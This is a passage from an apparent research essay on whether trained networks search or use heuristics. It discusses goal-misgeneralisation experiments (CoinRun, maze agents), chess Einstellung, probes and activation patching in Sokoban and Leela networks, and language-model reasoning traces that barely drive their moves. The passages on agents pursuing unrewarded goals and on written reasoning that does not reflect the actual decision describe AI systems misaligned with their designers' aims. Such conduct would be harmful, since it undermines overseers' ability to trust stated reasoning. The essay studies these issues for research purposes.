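The left side adds the totals for the two combinations where the push is wrong, and the right side adds those for the two where it is right. Since the sums are equal, no cut-off can separate the two wrong combinations from the two right ones. Such a network can choose the first push correctly in at most 75% of levels. Feng and colleagues used the same argument to prove that adding separate ratings of two successive points cannot, in general, detect an impossible step between them.

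A network that had memorised whole boards would do well on the training levels but fall to about 50% on the new ones. A search with an accurate model would do well on both, and so would a heuristic that had stored which gap each layout needs and checked whether the two matched. Counting thinking steps, as in the corridor levels, could help separate the search from the heuristic, because only a network that traces the second box's route to the gap should need more steps when that route is longer.

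## Experiments that insert distractors resembling the goal

A distractor shares surface features with the goal, or with a familiar solution, but is incorrect. A network that pursues it may have the wrong goal, or it may be reacting to surface features, and neither fault implies the other. A system that searches for the wrong object will take the shortest route to it, whereas Barnett's imagined lander steers into its red crater without searching. How often a network pursues distractors is therefore weak evidence about whether it searches.

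### Aim and method in one small maze

Suppose an agent moves through a maze one square at a time. The true goal is 6 squares to the west, at the end of an open corridor. A lookalike is 3 squares to the east, but a wall blocks the way after the first square. The only open route to the lookalike runs 6 squares north, 3 east and 6 south, 15 steps in all. In a second version of the maze, the experimenter removes the wall, so the lookalike is 3 steps away.

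| System | Wall in place | Wall removed |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher seeking the true goal | West, 6 steps to the goal | West, 6 steps to the goal |
| Searcher seeking the lookalike | North, 15 steps to the lookalike | East, 3 steps to the lookalike |
| Searcher that cannot tell them apart | West, 6 steps to the goal | East, 3 steps to the lookalike |
| System drawn to the nearest goal-like object in a straight line | East, into the wall | East, 3 steps to the lookalike |

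Without the wall, three of the four systems go to the lookalike, and two of those three are searchers. With the wall, even a searcher that cannot recognise the true goal walks straight to it. Telling all four systems apart therefore requires both mazes. The lookalike has the same appearance and position in both, so if a system's first move differs between them, it must be responding to the wall.

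A searcher can also have mixed aims. Suppose one values the true goal at 1 and the lookalike at *v*, and discounts each by 10% for every step needed to reach it. With the wall in place, it goes to the lookalike if *v* × 0.9^15 exceeds 0.9^6, which requires *v* above 2.58. Without the wall, any *v* above 0.73 is enough. A searcher that values the lookalike twice as much as the goal therefore makes the same choices, with and without the wall, as one that cannot tell them apart.

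The object a system picks depends heavily on its aim, so that choice is weaker evidence of whether the system searches or uses learned heuristics. A better test is to add obstacles that make a route longer without changing straight-line distances, then observe how the system's choices and paths change.

### CoinRun and the mazes

The best-known distractor experiments were designed to study agents' goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, which provides the only reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still crossed the levels competently but usually ran past the coin to the end. The researchers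 call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent's abilities carry over to a new situation but it pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

The share of coins collected is a misleading measure here, because an agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. In a repeat of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. Greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava could explain the small difference.

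In training, the rewarded coin always came with other cues, and weakening that link changed what the agents pursued. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the error much rarer. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar result, in which an agent whose training coins could appear anywhere in the last 20% of the level went on to find coins anywhere.

Another follow-up test by Langosco and colleagues gives evidence about how the agent chooses its moves. The training algorithm uses an actor, which picks the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was beside the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent kept moving right and passed through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. An agent that predicted the results of its moves and rated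 them with the critic would have stopped at the wall or come back to it, so the agent evidently did not search in that way. It might have searched using some other rating, but a simple learned preference for moving right explains the behaviour just as well.

CoinRun cannot settle the matter because the coin and the end of the level usually lie in the same direction. Mazes have forks where the agent must choose between directions. In one maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse with a piece of cheese always in the top right corner, and it then went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In another, the mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 cases, which excluded mazes where the red line lay on the way to the gem.

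A third experiment happened to include a lookalike that the agent could not reach. The agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening chests brought a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to gather every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to get the keys it already held, which were displayed in the corner of the screen. No sequence of moves could collect them, so a search that predicted results accurately would have rejected every route, even if its only aim was to gather keys. This behavior is stronger evidence against such a search than gathering surplus keys, which a searcher with the wrong aim would also do. However, Langosco and colleagues do not report how often it happened.

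They do not claim that their agents search, and they state that their work neither demonstrates nor addresses mesa-optimisation, the learned internal search that Hubinger and colleagues had described. Their test counts a path as goal-directed if it is more probable for an agent pursuing some reward than for a policy that pursues none. In a small grid, the test gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, but a learned rule that led efficiently to that location would score the same.

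### Does the mouse respond to route length?

In one of these mice, trained with the cheese anywhere in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right, Mini and colleagues found that straight-line distance to the cheese matters. In a follow-up on the AI Alignment Forum, Peli examined that finding more closely and came close to running the test in the grid example.

Of 10,000 random mazes, 5,239 had a fork where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Always making the same guess would have been right in 71.4% of them. A model was right in 82.4% using three distances: the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner. The two distances from the fork had a correlation of 0.886, because cheese that is near in a straight line is usually near by route as well. Dropping either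 one lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point, and in a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese did not lower it at all. This weakens the evidence that straight-line nearness attracts the mouse.

The evidence that route length matters is firmer. Peli and a collaborator edited mazes by hand to lengthen the route to the cheese without changing any straight-line distances. The mouse reliably became less likely to turn towards the cheese at the fork. They scored only that first move, so later errors did not affect the result. They do not report how many mazes they edited, but the result counts against the idea that the network's attraction to the cheese depends only on straight-line distance.

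This does not show that the mouse searches, because its choices also depended strongly on the straight-line distance between the cheese and the corner. That distance should not matter to a searcher that gives the cheese and the corner fixed values and compares the routes. Peli suspected a combination of learned heuristics, each with more influence in mazes that resemble the training mazes. Peli also described a searcher that might make the same choices. It would receive some value on every turn for being near the corner and a fixed bonus for reaching the cheese, without knowing that the cheese ends the game. Search with an unusual enough aim can therefore explain a pattern that looks like a sign of heuristics.

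Some internal evidence suggests that the network handles the right and wrong destinations in much the same way. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, another post on the forum, reports that many channels in the last convolutional layer signal a direction to move. These directions lead to the cheese when it is in the training region, but often lead to the corner when it is elsewhere. The error would then lie mainly in which destination the network heads for, however it computes the route.

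### Experiments from 2026

Testing agents with only one pair of objects can mislead researchers about what the agents prefer. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes. Some agents were trained on one goal throughout, and others on one goal and then another. They then offered each agent every possible pair from a set of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair.

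Brown and Young could predict most of the agents' preferences by giving each object a score for each agent. They used the difference between two objects' scores to predict how often the agent would choose one over the other. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the rest. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the mouse's preference for the yellow gem. After the second stage of training, the agents were still somewhat drawn to goals from the first.

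A stable ranking is good evidence of a consistent aim, but it is equally compatible with search and with a rule of moving towards whichever object has the stronger features. Brown and Young averaged over random mazes in which the closer object varied. The same runs could provide evidence about which method was used if someone also recorded the route length and straight-line distance to each object.

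Language models sometimes pursue distractors too. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a maze and asked it for one move at a time. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. The researchers then removed the door, making the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key. But 97.2% of its moves were optimal, and a random move will often bring an agent closer to a given square.

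In another maze, two routes to the goal were equally short and one contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. This suggests that the key attracted the model, but taking it did not lengthen the path, so a searcher could have used it to break the tie. Arghal and colleagues compared these runs with runs in the same maze without the key, but their results table does not include how often the model took that route when the key was absent, so some of the preference may have been for the route itself.

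An agent can also choose a bad move even when its internal activity contains information about route length. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three language models explore 5 by 5 grids, seeing only the neighbouring squares and a record of what they had already found. The researchers trained a simple decoder to estimate, from each model's internal activity, the distance to the goal after each possible move, given the obstacles found so far. The decoder worked even where an obstacle forced a detour and straight-line distance would have given the wrong answer. Yet in 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the decoder ranked the best move first but the model preferred a worse one. The reverse happened in less than 2%.

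The comparison somewhat favours the decoder, because Luo and colleagues trained it on the correct distances and never trained the models on this task. A decoder can also combine information that the model never combines. Even so, a move in the wrong direction does not prove that a model lacks information about where its moves lead.

### A familiar solution that hides a shorter one

Chess players show that a searcher can fall for a distractor. Psychologists use the term *Einstellung*, German for a mental set, when a familiar solution keeps people from finding a better one. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?*, tested this effect in players who can think several moves ahead.

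In the first experiment, the position contained a smothered mate in five moves, a famous pattern in which White sacrifices the queen to make Black block the king's last escape square. It also contained a less familiar mate in three. The researchers asked 34 strong players for the shortest win, with no time limit. Those who missed it then saw the same position with a black bishop on a different square, which ruled out the smothered mate but left the mate in three. Weaker players saw only this second position.

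| Players | Found the shorter mate with both available | Found it with the familiar mate removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | Not tested |
| International masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| Club players, class A | Not tested | 63% |
| Club players, class B | Not tested | 13% |
| Club players, class C | Not tested | 0% |

The masters did about as well with the familiar mate present as class B players did without it, even though the two groups differ by three standard deviations in playing strength. The second position is an essential control because it shows that the players who missed the shorter mate were able to find it. Having just studied almost the same position may have helped them get a perfect score, but the effect is too large for this to explain much of it.

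All the players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed gave up after a median of 8 or 9 seconds. When the shorter mate was the only one, masters took 44 seconds on average to find it and candidate masters took 120. The players who failed therefore seem to have stopped searching too early because they already had the familiar solution. Bilalić and colleagues put more weight on memory. They think stronger players recalled the relevant pattern more readily, because players who found the shorter mate had not searched longer than those who missed it. The two explanations are compatible, since a player who recalls the right pattern at once can stop early and still find the shorter mate.

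Another cause may be that a player's first idea keeps drawing their attention to the parts of the board that fit it, even while they believe they are looking for alternatives. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) found this effect using eye movements in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*. In a hybrid system, this would correspond to a heuristic that limits which moves the search considers.

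The 2008 experiments included two further tests. In the first, which used four positions where the familiar move was good but another was clearly better, 92% of grandmasters and international masters, 69% of masters and 35% of candidate masters found the better move. In the second, the distractor was a familiar reason to reject the right plan. The 12 players specialized in one opening and knew that a standard plan fails when a certain bishop stands on a certain square. In the critical position, the bishop was on that square, but the plan worked because a knight had also moved. Four of the five grandmasters found the plan. None of the other seven players did, though most of them mentioned it before dismissing it.

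### Similar errors in neural networks

The smallest chess network built by Ruoss and colleagues made an error that looks just like the one in the first experiment, but for a different reason. In a game against a human, it could have forced mate in three but chose a move that led to mate in five. The training data gave every forced mate the same value, a 100% chance of winning, so nothing in its training favored the shorter one. In the first experiment, the researchers had told the human players to find the shortest win. A program that searches could have made the same choice as the network if it had been trained on the same values.

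Other researchers have looked for mental sets in language models. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) uses puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, where contestants sort clues into groups and some clues seem to fit the wrong group. These puzzles test associations between words, so they offer little evidence about planning. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) tested GPT-4o and two Llama models on mathematics problems. Worked examples in the prompt made the models more accurate without changing how many steps they took. The paper concludes that the models have mental sets, because they needed several steps to reach good accuracy on simple problems. But a harmful mental set should make a model less accurate after it has seen a familiar method.

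A closer replication would give a chess network many pairs of positions like those of Bilalić and colleagues, with the familiar solution present in one and ruled out in the other. Positions where the better move wins by more would be preferable to ones where it only wins faster, because the network's training would then favor that move. If ruling out the familiar solution greatly raised the probability the network gives to the better move, the network would be showing an Einstellung effect. It might still be searching, as the human players were. Its heuristics could be overriding the result of the search, as Sandmann and colleagues found in Leela's network.

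### Varying resemblance and cost separately

A better test changes how much the distractor resembles the goal and, independently, how much it costs to pursue. Changes in resemblance mainly reveal the system's aim, and changes in cost reveal whether consequences affect its choice. Brown and Young's scores can be extended to cover both. Let *n* be the number of steps to an object and *e* its straight-line distance, with *G* for the goal and *L* for the lookalike. The log-odds of choosing the goal are then

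*s* + *β*(*n*_*L* − *n*_*G*) + *γ*(*e*_*L* − *e*_*G*)

where *s* is the system's preference for the goal's features over the lookalike's. A searcher should have a positive *β* and a *γ* of zero. A system drawn by straight-line nearness should have a positive *γ* and a *β* of zero.

In the grid example, a searcher with *s* = 1 and *β* = 0.2 chooses the goal 94% of the time with the wall in place and 60% of the time without it. A system with *s* = 1 and *γ* = 0.5 chooses the goal 38% of the time in both mazes. An experimenter who tested only the maze without the wall could not tell whether the systems differed in aim or in method.

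It is hard to estimate *β* and *γ* from random mazes because the two kinds of distance rise and fall together, as they did in Peli's data. Designed mazes can vary one without the other. If the experimenter opens a gap in the wall *k* squares north of the agent, the route to the lookalike takes 3 + 2*k* steps, but its straight-line distance is still 3. A searcher that cannot tell the objects apart should go to the lookalike when *k* is 1, because it is 5 steps away and the goal is 6, and to the goal when *k* is 2, because the lookalike is then 7 steps away. A system drawn by straight-line nearness should try to go east in both cases. The level editor described in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) can already make such changes, since some of its edits add or remove a wall without moving the cheese.

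The experimenter can then repeat the series with lookalikes that share the goal's colour, its shape, both or neither. Closer resemblance should change how long a detour a searcher will accept, but longer detours should still make it less likely to go to the lookalike. In the extreme case, the lookalike is completely sealed off and, like the keys that the agent already held, cannot be reached. A searcher with an accurate model should then ignore it, however closely it resembles the goal.

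Varying how long the network computes before acting is another way to detect hybrids of heuristics and search. Suppose a heuristic proposes the lookalike and a search then checks the route. When the network must act at once, it should often move towards a lookalike that is harmful to pursue, and it should do so less often after a few thinking steps. If pursuing the lookalike does little harm and the network mistakes it for the goal, it should keep going there however long it computes. The tempting push in Bush and colleagues' corridor levels was a harmful distractor, and extra thinking steps helped the network avoid it.

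## Checking the tests on networks whose workings are partly known

Researchers have looked inside several of the networks in these experiments and worked out part of how they choose their moves. For each of these networks, we can check whether a tester who saw only its behaviour would have reached the right conclusion.

### Reading and rewriting plans in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues read the DRC network's plans with linear probes, simple classifiers that multiply each internal value by a learned weight and add up the results. One probe predicted the direction in which a box would next leave each square, and another predicted the side from which the agent would next step onto it. Either could also output "never". For each square, the probes received only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network holds for that square.

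The probes' labels came from the network's later moves, so a successful probe was predicting what the network would do. Probes that read the network's memory did far better than probes that read the board, which suggests that the network, rather than the probe, had done most of the computation. Giving the probes the neighbouring squares as well hardly helped, so the network seems to store each part of its plan at the square it concerns. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait for five steps, the plan they decoded matched its later moves more and more closely.

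A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans. They made 400 levels with a short and a long route, 200 for walking to the boxes and 200 for pushing a box to its target. The network normally takes the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so when they added random patterns of similar strength instead.

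| Layer altered | Walking route, probe's patterns | Walking route, random patterns | Box route, probe's patterns | Box route, random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns worked surprisingly often, perhaps because any pattern that keeps the agent off the short route leaves only the long one. But the probes' patterns worked much better in every layer, so the network does act on the plans that the probes detect.

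The same study provides a check on the thinking-step test. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million. The better the probes could read a copy's plans, the more additional levels it solved when given five thinking steps, so for this network a gain from thinking steps was a good sign of planning.

### How the plan grows and why it fades

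Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) showed that the plan can be read without probes. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the board. They identified 59 as path channels. In a channel for pushes to the right, for example, a high value at a square means that a box there will go right. When they erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

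The network's weights show how the plan grows. The network first marks a few squares next to each box and each target. It then applies small grids of weights, called kernels, at every square. Plan extension kernels copy a mark to the next square in the same direction, some working forward from the boxes and others backward from the targets. The kernels that let a path turn are weaker, so a path normally turns only when it cannot go straight on. Walls produce negative values, and the kernels carry these back along the path, which erases its last part and lets another route grow. Where a square has marks for two directions, each weakens the other until the stronger one dominates.

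To test the erasing step, Taufeeque and colleagues changed the negative values at obstacles to positive ones. In one level, this led the network to plan a path through a wall. In cases from 512 levels, the change prevented the erasure 85.1% of the time in the channels for distant moves and 48.9% in those for nearer moves. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed similar channels and kernels.

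This process is close to search as defined here, because the network generates several paths, predicts where each push would take a box, and settles on one path. But it usually takes the shorter of two routes because paths grow at about the same speed and the shorter one connects first, not because it measures their lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this in a level with routes of 13 and 7 squares, where they planted a partial plan for each route. When each plan was missing only two squares, the network took the longer route, whose signal was stronger on arrival. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter route two, it took the shorter one.

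A tester who estimated *β*, the sensitivity to route length in the formula for distractors, would probably get a positive value for this network and conclude that it compares lengths. That conclusion would predict the network's choices well in ordinary levels but fail in levels where the shorter path starts late.

Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimiser and treat the strength of a path as its learned measure of value. Training penalised every step, but this measure does not count steps. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and it is debatable whether this measure qualifies, since the preference for short routes comes from the timing of the process.

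The path channels also explain why extra time did not help the network on zig-zag levels larger than 15 by 15. On a 40 by 40 board, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the marks weaken as a path grew, until it died out after 10 to 15 squares. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, so its weights never had to extend a path much further. The longest corridor that Bush and colleagues used was 14 squares, which is close to this limit.

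Taufeeque and colleagues then multiplied the weights that update and maintain the network's memory by 1.2. With this change, the network solved zig-zag levels up to 25 by 25 and a level with a misleading dead end on boards up to 40 by 40. Before the change, it had solved the dead-end level at 20 by 20 but not at 30 by 30. The paper's main text gives the factor for the 40 by 40 board as 1.4, but the appendix gives it as 1.2 and reports that with 1.4 the plan got stuck in a loop.

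A simplified calculation shows why such a small change can matter. Suppose a mark keeps 80% of its strength with each square it travels. After 14 squares, 4% remains (0.8^14). Multiplying the share kept by 1.2 gives 96%, which leaves 56% after 14 squares. Multiplying it by 1.4 gives 112%, so every mark grows as it travels, including those on wrong paths. The real network is more complicated, but its activity did become chaotic at 1.4.

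A network that searches can fail on large boards, even with extra time, if the signal its search relies on fades over long distances. A tester who saw only these failures would probably conclude that the network had learned rules for small boards, because more steps should help a search that had merely run out of them. The tester could check for a fading signal without looking inside the network, by keeping the board large and moving the boxes closer to their targets. If the fading signal is to blame, the network should succeed again, but if the network uses rules that depend on the size of the board, it should still fail.

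Taufeeque and colleagues do not know how the network decides when to switch from one box to another. Moving the agent by one square, or slightly reshaping an obstacle, sometimes changes the chosen plan in a way unrelated to which plan is best. Heuristics probably affect some of the network's choices, which would make it a hybrid of search and heuristics.

### Look-ahead in Leela

Leela's network holds a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can change the values for one square at a time. Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles, each with a single best line, that Leela solves and a weaker network does not. They paired each position with a copy that differed by one small change, such as an added or missing piece. The change had to affect Leela's choice strongly and the weaker network's only slightly, so that it would involve tactics rather than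 surface features. They then used a method called activation patching, running Leela on the original position while copying in the values for one square from the altered position.

The third move of the line, counting both players' moves, is Leela's follow-up to the opponent's reply. Patching that move's destination square in layer 10 reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, had an average effect of 0.55, which would lower 50% to 37%.

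Attention heads pass information between squares. Jenner and colleagues also found one that carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. When they set the connection between those two squares to zero, the log-odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect. A probe identified the third move's destination 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

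The choice of puzzles limits how far these results extend. In 83% of them, the opponent replies on the square where Leela's first move landed, often by capturing a sacrificed piece. Only 47% of the puzzles had this pattern before Jenner and colleagues filtered them, and the effects were weaker when the opponent replied on a different square.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz looked for longer lines and for alternatives to the best line, which Jenner and colleagues had not examined. Probes could detect the fifth move and, much less accurately, the seventh. A mate in four takes seven moves, counting both sides' moves, so many of the mates in the chess-composition test were longer than any look-ahead yet found in this network.

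To study alternative lines, Cruz used 609 puzzles with two roughly equal options, where Leela gave each first move a probability of about one half. Disturbing the third move's square in one line often made the network favour the first move of the other. This is the best evidence so far that Leela searches, because it is what would be expected if the network weighs the two lines against each other. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated the layers of a newer Leela network with simpler components that they could interpret. They found that the network processes different candidate moves largely in parallel, which is compatible with Cruz's result.

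However, the mechanism depends heavily on the geometry of the position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found matters most when the opponent captures on the square where the first move landed. In puzzles where all three moves land on different squares, no single head had much effect. Cruz concedes that the results cannot show whether the network is planning or matching patterns in a sophisticated way.

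### Solutions that the last layers discard

Sandmann and colleagues worked out which move Leela would choose if its processing stopped after each of its 15 layers. This let them find puzzles whose solutions its late layers override. They used filters like those of Jenner and colleagues to collect 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 puzzles that the network solves.

A correct answer in a middle layer could be luck, because those layers play weakly and their preferences keep changing. So Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. A probe identified the third move 79% of the time, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. They also examined forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still led one layer before the end. Cutting the single attention connection removed the correct move's lead in 29.9% of these puzzles.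 Look-ahead therefore contributes to at least some of the correct answers that the network later discards, though luck may account for others.

The winning line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two. The network also has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, this output rates the position after the correct move above the position after the network's chosen move, so a program that tried both moves and compared the ratings would almost always pick the correct one.

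To test whether a preference for safety was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the network's activity that made it give less weight to the opponent's threats. They derived the pattern from ordinary positions, not puzzles. This change produced the 71.7% recovery rate on forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more with the same setting but failed 129 it had previously solved.

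The steered network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set for which no layer had found the answer, so steering does more than recover solutions the network had already found. It makes the network play more boldly, which helps in puzzles because the winning move is often a sacrifice. The 71.7% figure may therefore overstate how often look-ahead had found the correct move. Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure in the newer network, though only in one position. The network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%, apparently because it gave too much weight to defensive considerations around one of its pawns.

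The network was not trained to prefer these safe moves. Sandmann and colleagues ran the forgotten puzzles through the tree search that produces Leela's training data, and the search gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average. This error differs from the slower mate that Ruoss and colleagues' network chose, because that network's training did not discourage slower mates.

Leela could miss a mate in two even if it can look three moves ahead. A hybrid should fail on shallow problems where the right move looks bad, but so should a network with no look-ahead. The probabilities of moves that the network does not choose could help to tell the two apart. If the right move is a sacrifice, for example, a tester could move a distant piece so that the sacrifice no longer works. If the sacrifice's probability then fell from, say, 6% to 1%, while a weaker network's probabilities barely changed,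 Leela would be responding to the sacrifice's consequences even though it had not chosen the move.

### Written lines that hardly affect the move

A language model may not rely on its written reasoning, even when that reasoning looks like a record of search. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, studied this in four-in-a-row, a game where two players take turns placing pieces on a 4 by 9 board and try to get four in a line. Full reasoning was available for 14 of the 27 models in their tournament, which gave 9,696 records. They used another model to turn each record into a tree of the moves mentioned in it.

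Among these models, those that wrote larger search trees won more often, and one model both wrote larger trees and won more when Chen and colleagues gave it a higher effort setting. The advantage came from considering more first moves. Once they allowed for the number of first moves considered, models that looked further ahead did not win more.

They then compared two ways of predicting each move from the written tree. Both rate positions by counting patterns such as two or three pieces in a row. The full-tree predictor rates the end of each line and works backward, assuming that both sides choose their best option. The short-sighted predictor rates only the position right after the model's own next move. The short-sighted predictor did better for every model they fitted, and it alone was right on 1,236 turns, compared with 512 for the full-tree predictor. Part of this margin may come from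 gaps in the trees, because working backward from a line that omits the opponent's best reply gives a misleading value.

A separate experiment by Chen and colleagues avoids that problem. They deleted parts of three models' written reasoning and had the models choose again. Deleting the final decision and everything about the chosen move changed the models' choices on 32.0%, 38.8% and 60.2% of turns. Restoring only the paragraphs about that move and its immediate consequences reduced these figures to 4.1%, 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper lines of play as well reduced them by at most another 2.1 percentage points.

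The model therefore hardly needed the deeper text once it had the rest. The deeper text may still have contributed earlier, if the restored paragraphs included verdicts that the model had reached by exploring deeper lines. The model could also have worked out some consequences internally, since it still had the board. A player that compares the positions after several possible moves is still searching by the definition used here, though only one move deep.

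People seem to play the same game differently. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, fitted a search model to people's moves and estimated that they plan 4 to 6 moves ahead, counting both sides. The language models' trees had an average maximum depth of 1.78. These figures are not directly comparable, because the language models' depth comes from written text and the human depth from a fitted model. The human estimate also drops if the fitted model stops searching once its choice is unlikely to change, and the players reported planning less far ahead. Comparing how well different kinds of model predict moves is safer, and for people a model that searches predicts them better than a short-sighted one.

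Tests of computing time can miss search if they record only wins and losses, as an experiment with people showed. Van Opheusden and colleagues gave 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated planning depth rose with the time allowed, but the players' results did not improve. According to the fitted model, they overlooked patterns on the board more often at the longest limit, which cancelled out the benefit of looking further ahead. The model also partly predicted how long players took and, in another experiment, where they looked, so it has some support beyond the moves themselves.

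### Where behaviour would have misled a tester

The table sets the likely conclusion from behaviour alone beside the evidence about how each system works.

| System | Evidence about its workings | Behavioural result | What a tester might have concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network, large boards | It extends and erases paths, but the signal fades after 10 to 15 squares | It fails on large zig-zag levels, even with more time | It learned rules for small boards |
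| Sokoban network, two routes | The path that connects first usually wins | It usually takes the shorter route | It compares the lengths of routes |
| Leela's network, forgotten puzzles | Look-ahead works, but later layers favour safe moves | It misses some mates in two | It cannot look three moves ahead |
| Language models, four-in-a-row | Deleting deeper lines hardly changes their moves | They write deep lines, and those that write larger trees win more | They win by looking further ahead |
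| People, four-in-a-row | A fitted model finds deeper search when they have more time | Extra time does not improve their results | They do not use extra time to search |

In three of the five cases, the tester would have missed a process that was operating. In the other two, the tester would have concluded that the system makes a more thorough comparison than it does. An interpretability researcher could have made the opposite mistake with Leela's forgotten puzzles by finding that look-ahead works normally and predicting from this that the network would solve them.

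### Limits of probes and interventions

A powerful probe can mislead by working out the plan itself instead of reading it from the network. For example, a decoder that predicts one step at a time can use its earlier predictions to construct a route. Arghal and colleagues reduced this risk in their maze experiments by making their decoder produce every step of a plan at once.

Even a simple probe may rely on values that accompany the plan without being part of it, as Taufeeque and colleagues found in the Sokoban network. They tried to change the network's action by altering its plan for the agent's movement, and succeeded 53.2% of the time with path channels but only 20.7% with probes. The gap was much smaller for box movements, with 86.3% success for path channels and 82.5% for probes.

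Probing and patching can also give conflicting results. In Leela, Cruz could decode information about the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves had no clear effect when they differed from the squares of Leela's own moves. The network may not use that information, or it may spread it over so many places that disturbing one makes little difference. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports that, in a language model, methods that work on the residual stream, the running total that a transformer passes from layer to layer, located factual recall but all failed to find planning, which a different technique had revealed. Failing to find a plan in a network is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

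A successful intervention shows that a network acts on a stored plan, but not how it produced the plan. A heuristic could map the board directly to a set of arrows, which a later stage follows. Altering the arrows would change the behaviour just as it did in Bush and colleagues' experiments. For the Sokoban network, the plan extension kernels provide evidence of how the plan is produced, because they show the path growing from square to square. Nobody has produced a comparable account of Leela.

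These reference cases are also a poor basis for estimating how often behavioural tests go wrong, because researchers mostly chose to examine the internal workings of networks that already seemed to plan. Few networks that succeed by heuristics alone have been studied well. DT-Net is an exception, though Knutson and colleagues inferred its rule from its answers and not from its weights. The cases are therefore more useful for learning how a test can miss a search than for estimating how often it would mistake a heuristic for one.

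## Why behaviour may leave the mechanism undetermined

More tests would have corrected some of the misreadings in the reference cases. But a general argument holds that no number of tests could ever show that a system searches:

1. Many different mechanisms can pass any finite set of tests.
2. A new test may rule out some of these mechanisms, but never all except one.
3. The mechanisms that remain always include at least one that does not search.
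4. Behaviour alone therefore cannot establish that a system searches.

The third step matters because, if every mechanism left after testing were some kind of search, a tester would know that the system searches, even without knowing exactly how. The argument therefore depends on whether a mechanism that does not search can match a search on every test.

### Equal outputs from different rules

Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses a computer that the philosopher Flanagan imagined. Given the numbers 1 to 5, it returns the same numbers, so a tester might conclude that it copies its input. Given 6, however, it returns 126. One rule that fits is

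(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*

The product is zero for the first five inputs and 120 for the sixth. However many inputs a tester tries, someone can write a similar product that is zero for all of them and large for the next one.

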